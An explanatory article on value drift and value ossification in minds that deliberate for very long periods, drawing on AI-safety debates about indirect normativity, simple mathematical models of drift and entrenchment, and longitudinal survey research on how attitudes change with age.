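# Value Ossification and Value Drift in Long-Lived Reasoners

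## What value drift and value ossification are

Value drift and value ossification are two ways a mind that reasons for a very long time can end up with the wrong values. In value drift, the mind's values change without good reason. Value ossification happens when those values become so fixed that even good reasons can't change them. Both became active questions in AI safety through proposals to hand hard decisions to an idealised version of a human. For example, you might let a copy of yourself think for ten thousand years and then do what it recommends.

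"Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is valuable, rather than a list of values. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote down an early and unusually exact version. He thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to a terrible outcome if an AI pursued it without caveats, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. He later described a variant in which people deliberate however they like and, after a very long time, grade the AI's behaviour on a scale from −1 to 1.

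A view in moral philosophy called "idealizing subjectivism" makes such schemes attractive. It holds that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, so the long-thinking copy's verdict settles what your values should be. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had leaned towards this view, but in *On the limits of idealized values* he doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard, partly because of problems with circularity and indeterminacy.

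### The 2019 exchange

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected to these schemes in 2019. He was responding to defenders who argued that building a safe AI takes a lot of thinking anyway, so it hardly matters if a simulated person does some of it. Armstrong distinguished two kinds of thinking. Ten copies of him working on ten theorems for a subjective week each seemed fairly safe. But he thought value drift was very likely in a copy that spent ten thousand years thinking about morality, since it could change its own values along the way. For cases in between, he suggested considering how long the thinking lasts, what kind of problem it concerns and how much information comes back out. He also compared the schemes to locking AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years, and wrote that everyone would see the problem with that plan but people worry less when the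 house is simulated.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written on these questions, asked why anyone needs to solve value drift now, when the copy could spend its first few years working out how to prevent it and the rest of its time on everything else. Dai worried more about the start. A person thinking alone for even a few years would probably go mad, so Dai thought somebody had to design a workable society of simulated people before the thinking began. Armstrong expected to fail if he had to protect his values with only the resources inside the simulation, though he allowed that he might succeed with the right companions.

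Dai's plan has a gap because the mind that designs the safeguard is exposed to drift while it works, and it will judge the safeguard by whatever values it has by then. But another participant, who also suggested running many copies and checking whether they agree, pointed out that anyone who refuses to delegate has to act after less thought, which is not obviously better than drift.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, feared the opposite, that values would harden "in the wrong position". Some people form their values in youth and never develop them further. By old age their values support one another and have lost contact with reality, and Turchin wrote that such people have no new wisdom to tell. After ten thousand years, a copy of such a person would still think roughly what the person thought at thirty.

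### Definitions

A long-lived reasoner is a person, an emulated mind (a software copy of a human brain), an AI system or a group that keeps deliberating for far longer than a human career. Extended deliberation is a long period of reflection whose conclusions are meant to settle important questions, including what to value.

A *belief* is a view about how things are, for instance that the last bus leaves at eleven. A *value* is a view about what matters and how much, such as a woman's conviction that she ought to keep her promise to meet a friend. Most decisions depend on both, as when she leaves the house at half past ten to catch the bus and keep her promise.

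*Value drift* is change in values that does not come from reasons the reasoner would endorse. A man who prizes time with his children takes a job with long hours, and fifteen years later he cares mainly about his rank in the firm. Tiredness and the people around him changed his values, and at the outset he would not have accepted either as a reason for the change. Drift is unbounded when nothing pulls the values back.

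*Value ossification* is the loss of the capacity to revise values in response to reasons that the reasoner would once have accepted as grounds for revision. For example, a man who learned thrift in a hungry childhood might have said at thirty that its purpose was to keep his family safe. At eighty, with plenty of money in the bank, he refuses to replace a heater that leaks fumes, even though he understands and accepts every step of the argument for replacing it.

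*Warranted stability* looks like ossification but is healthy. The values stay the same because the reasons considered so far support them, and they would change if the reasons did. For example, a doctor might have believed for forty years in telling patients the truth. She has listened to colleagues who would withhold painful news and found their arguments weak, but she would change her mind if she saw good evidence that honesty harmed her patients.

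*Lock-in* is a state in which the values or beliefs of a society or institution can no longer change in practice. For example, if a club's charter bars women and only its founders can amend it, the club is locked in once the founders have all died, even if every living member wants the rule gone.

Apart from lock-in, which concerns what an institution is able to do, two questions sort these cases.

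| | The values respond to good reasons | The values do not respond to good reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **The values move** | Moral learning | Value drift |
| **The values stay put** | Warranted stability | Value ossification |

The table sorts episodes rather than people, since the same person can be open to argument about diet and closed to it about family honour. It also shows that the two failures are less opposite than they sound, because both are in the right-hand column. A mind that doesn't respond to argument can still be changed by moods, flattery or accumulated small errors. Its values can drift for a century and then harden in the wrong position, so a remedy that only stops movement would not help once they had drifted. Nora Ammann's workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* addresses both failures by requiring that AI systems neither cause illegitimate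 changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

### Telling the cases apart

Asking the doctor and the thrifty man about their values every year for twenty years would not tell them apart, because each would give the same answer every time. To distinguish them, a tester has to give each a good reason to change and see whether he or she responds to it. A bad argument won't work, because a healthy mind ignores bad arguments too. A mind can also stop responding to an old kind of reason without having ossified. For example, someone who took disgust as a sign that an act was wrong at twenty might later come to distrust disgust through argument. The tester therefore needs some idea of what a good reason looks like, and people observing a mind that has thought for millennia may not have one.

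Drift and moral learning are just as hard to separate, since both show up as change, and some measures don't distinguish them. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of simulated people played by language models, places each persona's values on a five-point scale and records drift whenever its position over a whole history of conversations differs from its position in the first two. On the stricter scoring, the share of personas that drifted ranged from 1.9% with GPT-4o to 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B. This measure counts a persona that changed its mind after hearing an excellent argument the same as one that was simply worn down. Low rates don't show that a persona's values are healthy either, because a persona that never moves may be ignoring everything it hears.

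One can instead ask how the change came about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world AI use, sets out criteria for when a conversation with an AI has distorted a user's value judgments. The criteria exempt users who think over the AI's perspective and arrive at a new view that feels authentically theirs, and users who adjust a position based on a factual misunderstanding once the AI corrects it. These exemptions seem about right for a single conversation. Over a very long period, however, the feeling of authenticity is poor evidence of how someone's values changed, because once they have drifted far enough, the new values are authentically theirs and feel that way.

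*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that guarding against harmful drift requires some stance on what makes a value better. One criterion it considers is whether the new value repairs an error or omission in the old one. For example, a person torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for whoever they are talking to, which includes both and explains when each should come first. The careerist's love of rank repairs no such error or omission in his love of his children. This is a better criterion than a feeling, though a clever reasoner could probably make up a story of repaired errors for almost any change.

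In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagined a version of himself who sets out to become more altruistic, extends his concern to all sentient creatures, then to all living things, and continues in small steps until the result is absurd. Readers disagreed about what had gone wrong, or whether anything had. Lukas Gloor was reminded of an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people because rights for women would come next, which suggests that an outcome's seeming absurd from the start is little evidence against it. A reader writing as Carinthium proposed letting the first Armstrong argue with the last and accepting the change only if the first was persuaded. Viliam Bur asked how anyone would tell persuasion from hypnosis in such a debate.

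An advantage of Carinthium's test is that it gives weight to the starting values. The same discussion also raised a drawback: a thoroughgoing racist might never approve of a version of himself who had stopped being racist. A veto strong enough to catch all drift will also block some moral learning.

### Ageing without decay

Turchin granted that the ageing of brain cells explains part of the rigidity he saw in old people. He thought a second process also contributed, which he called "informational aging", in which the links between thoughts harden like conditioned reflexes. For example, each time he started to eat, he thought of the same number, which had nothing to do with food. The distinction matters because a long-lived reasoner may have no cells to age. An emulated mind on well-maintained hardware would still become rigid if learning itself causes rigidity.

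Some evidence from the human brain fits Turchin's idea. In *The Brain Ages Optimally to Model Its Environment*, Moran, Symmonds and colleagues (2014) recorded the brain responses of 97 healthy people aged 20 to 83 as they listened to a repeated tone, occasionally interrupted by a different one. The team fitted a model of the brain's hearing network to each person's recordings and tested which of its 37 parameters predicted age. Only one stood out, the amount by which a connection in the right hemisphere changed as the brain learned the common tone. This change was smaller in older people, while the connection's underlying strength was steady across ages. Moran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the older brain already has a good, simple model of its world and so has less need to update it. On their theory, such a brain does well in familiar surroundings but worse than a younger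 one after a lasting change in environment. This is close to a description of ossification, but the study only measured responses to tones. It also compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, and all of them had ageing cells.

Simulations can separate the effects of learning from those of biological aging. Michael Ramscar and colleagues, in *The myth of cognitive decline* (2014), found that learning models reproduce age-related changes in adults' test performance just by acquiring knowledge, because a fuller memory takes more searching. Brown, Gruijters and Kotz (2022), in *Prediction in the Aging Brain*, describe another simulation in which more experience of language, independently of age, made new word pairs harder to learn. They also note that the senses dull with age and that brain regions that help to update old associations shrink. The simulations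 show that a mind can slow down without decaying, but how much of human rigidity arises this way is still an open question, and learning word pairs slowly is very different from refusing to reconsider a value.

Part of the human pattern may be a sensible response to having less time left. In the model in *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma*, a creature near the end of its life does best to stop learning and rely on what it already knows. A reasoner with ten thousand years ahead of it lacks this reason to stop, so on this count it should stay curious for much longer than a person does.

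The economist Robin Hanson is less hopeful. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he defends the hypothesis that brains and many other systems that adapt to one context tend to become fragile and harder to readapt to another. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had offered Linux as a counterexample, since Linus Torvalds wrote it to run Unix on 386 PCs and, after heavy updating, it runs much of the internet and underlies Android. Hanson replied by distinguishing a system's content, which one can change without disturbing the rest, from its architecture, which is everything else. He argues that the architecture becomes harder to change as more content is fitted to it, and he suspects that long-lived software grew large because its core stayed the same.

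Applied to values, this would mean that a mind could spend centuries revising its view of which charities deserve money, while its premise that suffering is what counts became harder to question as more conclusions came to depend on it. The reply does make the hypothesis difficult to refute, since Hanson can say of any system that stays flexible that its architecture never had to change.

### Why evidence about beliefs comes in

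Much of the research on drift and ossification studies beliefs, attitudes or working habits rather than values, largely because they are easier to measure. It is still relevant to values, because people hold many of their values partly because of what they believe, like the users in *Who's in Charge?* who revise a moral position once they learn the facts. People also rely on the same memory and habits of argument for both. It is uncertain how far the rates found in this research apply to values. Experience exposes false beliefs, as when someone who is wrong about the time of the last bus misses it, but a person with a mistaken value may never encounter anything that reveals the mistake. This suggests that values drift further than beliefs before something corrects them, and that ossified values last longer. That is only a guess, and if there are no facts about what is valuable, it is not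 even clear what would count as a correction.

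## Simple models of how values wander and harden

Nobody can watch a mind reason for ten thousand years, but fairly simple mathematical models show how small changes in its values would add up over that time. These models represent a value as a single number, or as one side of a yes-or-no question, which leaves out nearly everything interesting about values. But we can use them to calculate how far a mind's values would drift and how long a mistake would last, and to see which assumptions the results depend on.

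### A random walk, with and without a pull

A random walk can model how a woman's values wander. Her values are a point on a line, where further left means more loyalty to her own circle and further right means more equal concern for strangers. Each year her moods, her company and small lapses of memory push the point a little to the left or right, and no push depends on the one before.

Let σ be the size of a typical yearly push (its standard deviation) and t the number of years. Because the pushes are independent, their variances add, so the variance of her position after t years is σ²t. Her typical distance from where she started is the square root of that, σ√t. If σ is one unit, too small a change for her friends to notice in a single year, she will typically be ten units away after a hundred years and a hundred units away after ten thousand. The typical distance keeps growing, but more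 slowly than time, because many of the pushes cancel out.

Suppose she can notice that she has moved, perhaps through an old diary or a friend who argues with her, and each year she undoes a share k of her distance from some central point. This multiplies the variance of her position by (1 − k)², and that year's random push adds σ². The variance stops growing when these effects balance, at σ² / (k(2 − k)). If she undoes only 1% of the distance each year, she will typically be about 7σ from the centre, even after a million years. At 10% a year, she will typically be a little over 2σ away.

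This small correction gives her a lot of protection, but its benefit depends on where the centre is. If the centre is the values she ought to have, then k is her *correction rate*, the share of her remaining error that she removes in each period of reflection. If the centre is what her parents taught her, and they were wrong, the same pull keeps her close to their mistake permanently.

The pushes may also lean slightly to one side, and over long periods this matters more than their size. Suppose they lean to the left by a twentieth of a unit a year. In the first century the lean moves her five units, less than the random pushes do. After 400 years the two effects are equal, and after ten thousand years the lean has moved her 500 units, because its effect grows in proportion to time rather than to the square root of time. A 1% pull would limit the lean's effect to five units. Someone planning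 a very long deliberation should therefore probably worry more about a faint, consistent bias, such as one towards convenient conclusions, than about noise.

Language models offer a small test of whether such a pull exists. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three open models play customers with particular goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. At each turn they measured how far each model's next-word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, a stronger reference model. The gap settled around some level instead of growing. Restating the customer's goal at turns four and seven lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

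This is weak evidence about values. The conversations lasted about ten turns, and Dongre and colleagues were studying whether models lose track of their instructions, which they distinguish from changes in the models' values. They also inferred the pull partly because the gap tended to shrink after it had been large. Measurement noise would produce the same pattern, since a lower reading usually follows an unusually high one.

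### Shrinking weight on new evidence

Someone who is trying to find something out will change differently from the woman on the line, who isn't. For example, a man wants to know what share of his income he ought to give away. He starts with a hunch, which he counts as one observation. Each year something happens to him that suggests a figure, though with a lot of error, and he takes the average of all the figures so far.

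After nine observations, the next one is averaged with those nine and the hunch, so it gets a weight of 1/11. After 999, the next one gets a weight of 1/1001. Suppose his average is 5% and a visit to a refugee camp points to 16%. The visit raises his average by one percentage point if it comes after nine observations, but by only about a hundredth of a point if it comes after 999.

If the right figure never changes, he is doing exactly what he should, because a thousand observations are better evidence than one. To his friends this would still look like ossification. But he will adapt too slowly if the right figure moves, perhaps because he has become rich or the need around him has grown. If it jumps from 5% to 16% after 999 observations, he will need another thousand to get halfway there.

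Engineers who track aircraft with noisy radar have the same problem, and a standard solution is the Kalman filter. It's a rule for how much weight to put on each new observation when the target moves at random. Let q be the variance of the target's movement between observations, and r the variance of the error in each observation. Let P be the variance of the man's own uncertainty just before a new observation arrives. The best weight on that observation, which engineers call the gain, is

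K = P / (P + r)

If he is very unsure, P is large and he should move most of the way to the new figure. Taking the observation into account cuts his uncertainty to (1 − K)P, which works out to Kr. Then the target moves again, which adds q. After many rounds the cut and the addition balance, so that P = Kr + q. Rearranging the definition of K gives P = Kr / (1 − K). Both expressions equal P, so they equal each other, and simplifying leaves

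K² / (1 − K) = q / r

Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, derive the same condition in a slightly different form. If the target's movement has a hundredth of the variance of the noise, q/r is 0.01 and K is about 0.095. The gain starts high, falls as the man learns, and then stops falling:

| Observations so far | Weight on the next one if the target stays still | Weight on the next one if q/r = 0.01 |
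|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.091 | 0.120 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.095 |

With a steady gain K of 0.095, each observation counts for about 90% as much as the one after it. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) gives the length of such a memory as −1/ln(1 − K), the age at which an observation has lost about 63% of its original weight, which here is ten observations. A man who tracks the target this way rightly forgets most of what happened to him more than a few decades ago, because it is evidence about where the target used to be.

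Suppose instead that he wrongly assumes the target is fixed and averages all his observations for a thousand years while it moves. His typical error is then about 1.8 times the typical error in a single observation, so he would do better to use only last year's observation. He doesn't notice the problem because he calculates his error to be nearly sixty times smaller than it really is. The opposite mistake is to keep the gain at 0.095 when the target never moves. His estimate then keeps fluctuating and is never more accurate than a plain average of twenty observations. He doesn't ossify, but his accuracy stops improving after about twenty years.

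It is hard to say which mistake a very old reasoner would be making. If the deepest moral truths are the same in every century, the reasoner is right to let the weight it gives new evidence about them shrink towards zero. But many of the values people live by partly respond to circumstances, as thrift does to poverty, and circumstances keep changing. The reasoner also has to estimate how fast the right values change, and if it does this by averaging too, it could become set in the view that nothing important changes any more.

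Donker van Heel and Shephard also consider an estimate with an anchor, in which a share of every update goes to a long-run average rather than to the latest observation. A cautious founder might do something similar with a charter. Suppose 30% of each update goes to the charter's figure of 5%, and every new observation points to 16%. The estimate will climb to 12.7% and stay there. The anchor limits how far bad evidence can move the reasoner, but it also permanently blocks 30% of the change that good evidence would otherwise produce.

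### Misreading unwelcome evidence

The averaging man may give new evidence too little weight, but he reads it correctly. People often misread evidence against what they already think. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) cites an experiment by the psychologists Darley and Gross, who asked students to judge a nine-year-old girl's reading level. Some students had seen her in a well-off neighbourhood and others in a poor one, and the two groups' ratings differed by 0.39 of a school grade. Other students from both groups also all watched the same video of her answering questions with mixed success, and the gap between their ratings was 0.96 of a grade.

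The economists Rabin and Schrag modelled the long-term effects of this habit. Their reasoner starts undecided between two views, one true and one false. He might be a father wondering whether strictness is good for his children, in a case where it isn't. Signals arrive one at a time, and each has a 60% chance of being right. Once he leans towards one view, he misreads half of the signals against it as signals for it. He doesn't know he does this, and otherwise he updates perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

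Suppose he has come to favour strictness, and that view is false. Of the signals that arrive, 40% wrongly support strictness, and he reads those correctly. The other 60% count against it, but he misreads half of them, or 30% of all signals, as support. He therefore reads 70% of signals as support for the false view.

His lead is the number of supporting signals he thinks he has seen minus the number of opposing ones. It rises by one with probability 0.7 and falls by one with probability 0.3. By a standard result about random walks, the chance that it ever drops to one below its current level is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. To get back to neutral from a lead of five, it has to make that drop five times, so the chance is (3/7)⁵, or about 1.4%.

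| Lead for the false view | How sure he is | Chance of ever returning to neutral if he misreads half of unwelcome signals | The same chance if he only overlooks half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 43% | 75% |
| 2 | 69% | 18% | 56% |
| 5 | 88% | 1.4% | 24% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.02% | 6% |

At a lead of five the father is only 88% sure, and he would probably describe himself as open to persuasion. If he read every signal correctly, he would be certain to return to neutral eventually, whatever his lead. Rabin and Schrag remark that a reasoner who overlooks unwelcome signals would behave in broadly the same way. That's true, but the last column shows that ignoring half of one's critics is much less dangerous than mistaking them for supporters.

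Even if the signals never stop, a father who starts from neutral has a 34% chance of becoming permanently certain of the false view. With a mild enough bias, he would eventually give it up. If signals are right with probability θ, a false view can last forever only when the share of unwelcome signals he misreads exceeds 1 − 1/(2θ). For signals that are right 60% of the time, the threshold is one in six.

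More accurate signals help much more than additional ones. If signals were right 90% of the time and he still misread half of the unwelcome ones, his chance of ending up certain of the false view would be only 2%. But as signals get weaker, the threshold falls towards zero, so almost any bias is enough. This is a problem for values, because evidence on moral questions tends to be weak and open to interpretation. In one of Rabin and Schrag's examples, signals are right 55% of the time and the reasoner misreads a third of the unwelcome ones. If he starts 60% sure of the false view, he has nearly an 80% chance of never giving it up.

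The model is crude in several ways. The father misreads evidence just as often when he only slightly favors one view as when he is certain, though Rabin and Schrag expect similar results from a bias that grew with conviction. He never discovers his own bias, whereas a real father might, and could then discount his impressions. He also never reconsiders old evidence. A colleague suggested to Rabin and Schrag that people who change their minds may reinterpret everything they have seen to fit the new view, which would make them more overconfident.

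If the father read his signals correctly, he couldn't predict which way his opinion would move next. Instead, it tends to move further towards the side he already favors. This is *belief entrenchment*, which researchers look for in language models using the Martingale Score.

### Early luck in Pólya's urn

The father is wrong about something, but values can also harden where no evidence bears on the question. Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007) describes many models in which whatever happens becomes more likely to happen again. The simplest is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. You draw one at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat.

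The balls might stand for decisions. A woman often has to choose between helping her family and being fair to outsiders. Each time, she remembers one of her past decisions at random and does the same again. The share of decisions that favour her family swings at first and then settles. Pemantle's exact result is that if she starts with one past decision of each kind, the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. She is as likely to end up favouring her family more than 90% of the time as between 45% and 55% of the time.

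Early draws cause most of the random variation in the final share of red. With ten balls in the urn, seven of them red, the final share will typically differ from 70% by about 14 percentage points. With ten thousand balls and the same share, it will differ by about half a point. Economists call this lock-in, although no rule prevents the share from changing and each draw is as random as the last.

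This kind of hardening is difficult to detect because the urn's draws follow exactly the same statistics as draws made with a fixed proportion picked at random before the start. So even with a perfect record of her decisions, the woman couldn't tell whether they had slowly revealed a character she always had or whether the first few had formed it by accident.

How final the result is depends on details the basic urn leaves out. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, which gives popular colours a larger advantage. Then eventually every draw is the same colour, and there is a 54% chance that the first colour drawn is the only one ever drawn. In the basic urn, that chance is zero.

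A small change in the other direction seems to undo the effect completely. In Bernard Friedman's version, each draw also adds some balls of the colour that was not drawn. Pemantle notes that even if each draw adds a thousand balls of the drawn colour for every one of the other, each colour's share always ends up at one half, which many people find hard to believe. This sounds like an easy way to correct for early luck. The woman could, now and then, make herself recall the case for the other choice.

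But this can take longer than any reasoner will live. With a thousand balls to one, halving the share's distance from one half takes about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws as there have been so far. With nine balls to one, it takes 32 times as many, so an urn that is 90% red after a hundred draws will on average be about 70% red after 3,200 and 60% red after a hundred thousand. To overcome the effects of early luck within its lifetime, a reasoner has to give the neglected side substantial weight.

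Noise can also help if one option really is better. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) models a single agent whose choices depend on its memory of earlier ones, and who can get trapped in a poorer choice. For exponential distributions, there is a level of noise at which the agent always escapes and ends up with the choice that has the best returns. So randomness, which caused the problems on the line, can also keep a mind from hardening. But this agent can learn from its returns which choice is better, while the woman with the urn has no comparable feedback.

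### Drift that ends in an attractor

Drift can also lead to ossification. An *attractor* is a set of values that nearby values tend to move into and then not leave. The woman on the line, whose yearly pushes are one unit in size, might start ten units to the left of an attractor such as fanaticism. Once she reaches it, she stops listening to reasons for leaving.

An unbiased random walk on a line eventually reaches any given point, by the same result that Rabin and Schrag used for the father's lead. The woman is therefore certain to become a fanatic, though nothing pushes her to the right more than to the left. Of many people in her position, half would be fanatics within about 220 years, three-quarters within a thousand and 92% within ten thousand. Anyone who met her afterwards would find her rigid and might suppose that she had reached her views by argument.

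If there are several attractors, she will usually end up in a nearby one. Suppose a wise and settled outlook, which she would also never leave, lies thirty units to the left. She then has a 75% chance of reaching fanaticism first, because it is three times closer. The calculation does not depend on how good or bad each outlook is.

A pull towards the centre no longer guarantees her safety, because a long run of pushes in the same direction can still carry her into the attractor. But it can delay this enormously. If she undoes 5% of her distance from the starting point each year, she will typically stay out of the attractor for a few thousand years, and at 10%, for a few hundred thousand. Small differences in the correction rate, which would hardly show in an ordinary lifetime, could therefore determine how a very long deliberation ends.

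Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* applies the idea to whole civilisations. He compares their values to a golf ball that rolls around at random for a long time and might eventually fall into a hole, where it stays until something outside knocks it out. He adds that the ball may never fall in. His caution is reasonable, because real values have many dimensions, and a random walk in many dimensions can miss a small hole forever. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk on a flat grid always returns to its starting point eventually, but that one on a three-dimensional grid may not. Its chance of returning is only about 34%.

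Whether a drifting mind hardens depends largely on the shape of the attractor. An unwillingness to reconsider can go with almost any other values, so a mind could harden as a fanatic about honesty, family, or the number of paperclips in the world. In that case the attractor is like a wall along one whole side of the space of values, and an unbiased random walk will hit it however many other dimensions there are. If only one precise combination of values were stable, a drifting mind would probably never find it.

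There is some historical evidence that civilisation has not met such a wall so far. Tomasik points out that humans value quite different things from their fish ancestors, and that values have changed a great deal even in the last few centuries. Technology might change this. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) could faithfully pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, perhaps trillions, if the great majority of the world's powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. The claim is mostly about feasibility, and Forethought says much less about how likely anyone is to do this.

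Even a small annual chance of fixing values permanently would add up. If a civilisation with the technology to do this had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing it each year, its chance of going ten thousand years without doing it would be about 1 in 22,000. The values it fixed would be whichever ones it happened to hold at the time.

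## How stable human attitudes are across a lifetime

Nobody has centuries of data on the pull that limits drift or on how quickly people stop learning, but since the 1950s survey teams have asked the same people the same questions more than once. Most of the questions are about *attitudes*, which are favourable or unfavourable views of particular things, such as the death penalty or working mothers. An attitude usually mixes beliefs with values. A woman might oppose the death penalty because she doubts that it deters murder, or because she thinks the state should never kill. If her reason is the first, she could change her attitude without changing her values.

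### Four views of age and openness

According to the *impressionable years* hypothesis, people form their basic outlook in early adulthood, when they first vote, work full time and take an interest in public life, and it changes little after that. Under the *increasing persistence* hypothesis, people gradually become more resistant to change as their experiences accumulate and they settle among friends who share their views. Under the *life stages* hypothesis, resistance peaks in middle age and then falls, because old people lose friends who shared their views, leave their jobs and find it harder to think of counterarguments. According to the *lifelong openness* hypothesis, people stay at least somewhat persuadable at every age. Because this view concerns how open people are overall, it is compatible with different patterns of change.

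| Hypothesis | Openness at 20 | Openness at 50 | Openness at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionable years | High | Low | Low |
| Increasing persistence | High | Medium | Low |
| Life stages | High | Low | Higher again |
| Lifelong openness | At least some | At least some | At least some |

A steep early fall in openness doesn't prove that youth is a special period. If the man who averaged his evidence about charity had started at 18, he would have given the next observation a weight of 1/2 at 18, 1/12 at 28 and 1/42 at 58. Most of the fall comes in the first ten years, although he follows the same rule throughout.

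### Telling change from noise

Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, compared the first two hypotheses using three panels of American voters, interviewed in 1956–60, 1972–76 and 1980. Their main obstacle was noise in the survey answers. Someone who mildly favours a policy may answer "agree" one year and "neither" the next without changing her mind. If young people's answers vary more than older people's, young people may be changing their views more or just answering more carelessly.

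Three interviews can separate real change from the noise of careless answers, because only real change accumulates. Suppose people's answers correlate at 0.60 between the first and second interviews, and again between the second and third. (A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else.) If noise were the only reason these correlations were below 1, the first and third interviews would also correlate at 0.60. If they correlate at 0.54 instead, real change over the longer gap has reduced the correlation by a tenth. People's true attitudes then correlate at 0.90 from one interview to the next, and most of the apparent inconsistency is noise.

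Krosnick and Alwin used statistical models to separate attitude change from noise in the answers of people of different ages. Stability was lowest among 18- to 25-year-olds and higher through the rest of life, which fits the impressionable years hypothesis better than gradual hardening. People aged 66 to 83 gave less consistent answers than the middle-aged, but in the models this reflected more noise rather than more change.

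Henry and Sears (2009) studied symbolic racism, a form of prejudice that people express largely as moral criticism of black Americans. They found that it had mostly formed by voting age, grew firmer during adulthood and became less coherent in late life. This loss of coherence could mean that old people were reconsidering their views, or only that their answers had become noisier.

### Arguing with people of different ages

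Stability is also a poor measure of openness, because some people may never have met anyone who disagreed with them. Tyler and Schuller tried to allow for this in 1991 by asking people about experiences that might have changed their attitudes. Their estimates of stability suggested that attitudes gradually harden with age. But the link between people's experiences and their later attitudes was strongest among older people, which they took as a sign that older people were more open.

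Visser and Krosnick (1998), in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, pointed out that people's attitudes could influence the experiences they report, instead of the reverse. For example, someone who already distrusts the police might provoke an officer into being rude, see rudeness where there was none, or remember the meeting as worse than it was. Visser and Krosnick instead gave people of all ages the same challenge and looked at who changed their minds.

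In a telephone survey, Visser and Krosnick asked 1,511 Americans whether the United States should use force in an imaginary war, and then whether they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite. Overall, 46% said they would. In the fitted curve, that share fell by about 15 percentage points between the ages of 18 and 62, then rose by about five points by age 89. In another survey, 1,113 people in the San Francisco area gave their views on four policies about race and heard a short objection to each. The youngest and oldest were again the most likely to change their minds. This pattern remained after Visser and Krosnick controlled for how much people wanted others to accept them, which suggests that respondents were not simply trying to please the interviewer.

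A third survey put no pressure on people to agree. Interviewers asked 505 people in Ohio whether global warming would be good or bad, either before or after a series of questions about its likely effects. Thinking through the effects made people more negative about warming, and the shift was largest among the youngest and oldest.

These results favour the life stages hypothesis, although the effects are small. The late rise was only marginally significant in the first survey, but the pooled evidence for it was stronger. Visser and Krosnick also found that people in middle age considered their attitudes more important, felt more certain of them and believed they knew more about the issues. Most people wrongly expect openness to decline steadily with age.

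But changing an opinion during a telephone survey is doubtful evidence of a healthy mind. In the race survey, 73% of people abandoned at least one of their four positions after a one-sentence counterargument. The interviewer had a counterargument ready whichever side they took. Someone who yields to each new objection is at risk of drift, and may return to the old opinion by the following week. Visser and Krosnick list a declining ability to argue back as one possible reason that attitudes become easier to change late in life.

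### Power in middle age

If resistance to attitude change does peak in middle age, the steady accumulation of experience can't fully explain it. Eaton, Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course*, proposed that the cause is partly social. Middle-aged people hold more of the powerful jobs, other people expect the powerful to be resolute, and powerful people come to value resoluteness themselves.

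National surveys supported some of these steps. Power at work peaked at around fifty, and middle-aged people were the most likely to say that it's better to have definite opinions about lots of things than to stay neutral on most issues. To test whether power causes this preference, Eaton and colleagues gave 49 students a vocabulary exercise. For some students, half of the target words concerned power, such as "boss" and "dominate". In this group, 62.5% preferred definite opinions, compared with 24% of the others.

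That is a very large effect from a few words in a very small sample, and other researchers have failed to reproduce many results from experiments of this type. The students also only stated a preference and didn't have to respond to an argument.

In the most direct test, about 1,450 people from a national sample, who all supported the death penalty or were neutral about it, read a case against it. Among men, those in middle age changed their views least, and those who spent most of their working time supervising others changed less than other men. Differences in this power accounted for part of the link between age and resistance to change. Women's power at work also peaked in middle age, yet neither age nor power predicted how much they changed, and Eaton and colleagues could not say why. Stubborn men may also be more likely to become supervisors. The evidence that power makes people more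 resistant to change is therefore suggestive at best, but it raises the possibility that a person could become more open again after giving up a position of power.

### Settled dispositions and active updating

In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few still supported one that the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, dropped the question. Either many people changed their minds, or older people died and younger ones with different views took their place, a process sociologists call *cohort replacement*.

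Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for evidence in how individuals' answers change. They compared two models:

- Active updating: this answer = the previous answer + new influences
- Settled dispositions: this answer = a fixed baseline + temporary influences

Suppose a man meets several happy children of working mothers and becomes more favourable to mothers working. Under active updating, he starts from this new position at the next interview, as in a random walk with no pull toward a baseline. Under settled dispositions, the pull is strong enough to return him fully to his baseline before that interview.

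Kiley and Vaisey tried to tell the models apart by predicting people's third answers from their first two. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does, because it reflects any changes since the first. If people have fixed baselines, the two answers should predict the third equally well. They applied this test to 183 questions that the same people answered three times in the General Social Survey, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

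About 40% of the questions showed no sign of active updating, and most of the rest showed only a little. Lasting change was somewhat more common among people under about thirty. It was also more common in public behaviour, such as going to church or belonging to a party, than in private attitudes, perhaps because other people help sustain a public change. Attitudes to gay rights, which were intensely debated in public at the time, were among the exceptions that showed lasting change.

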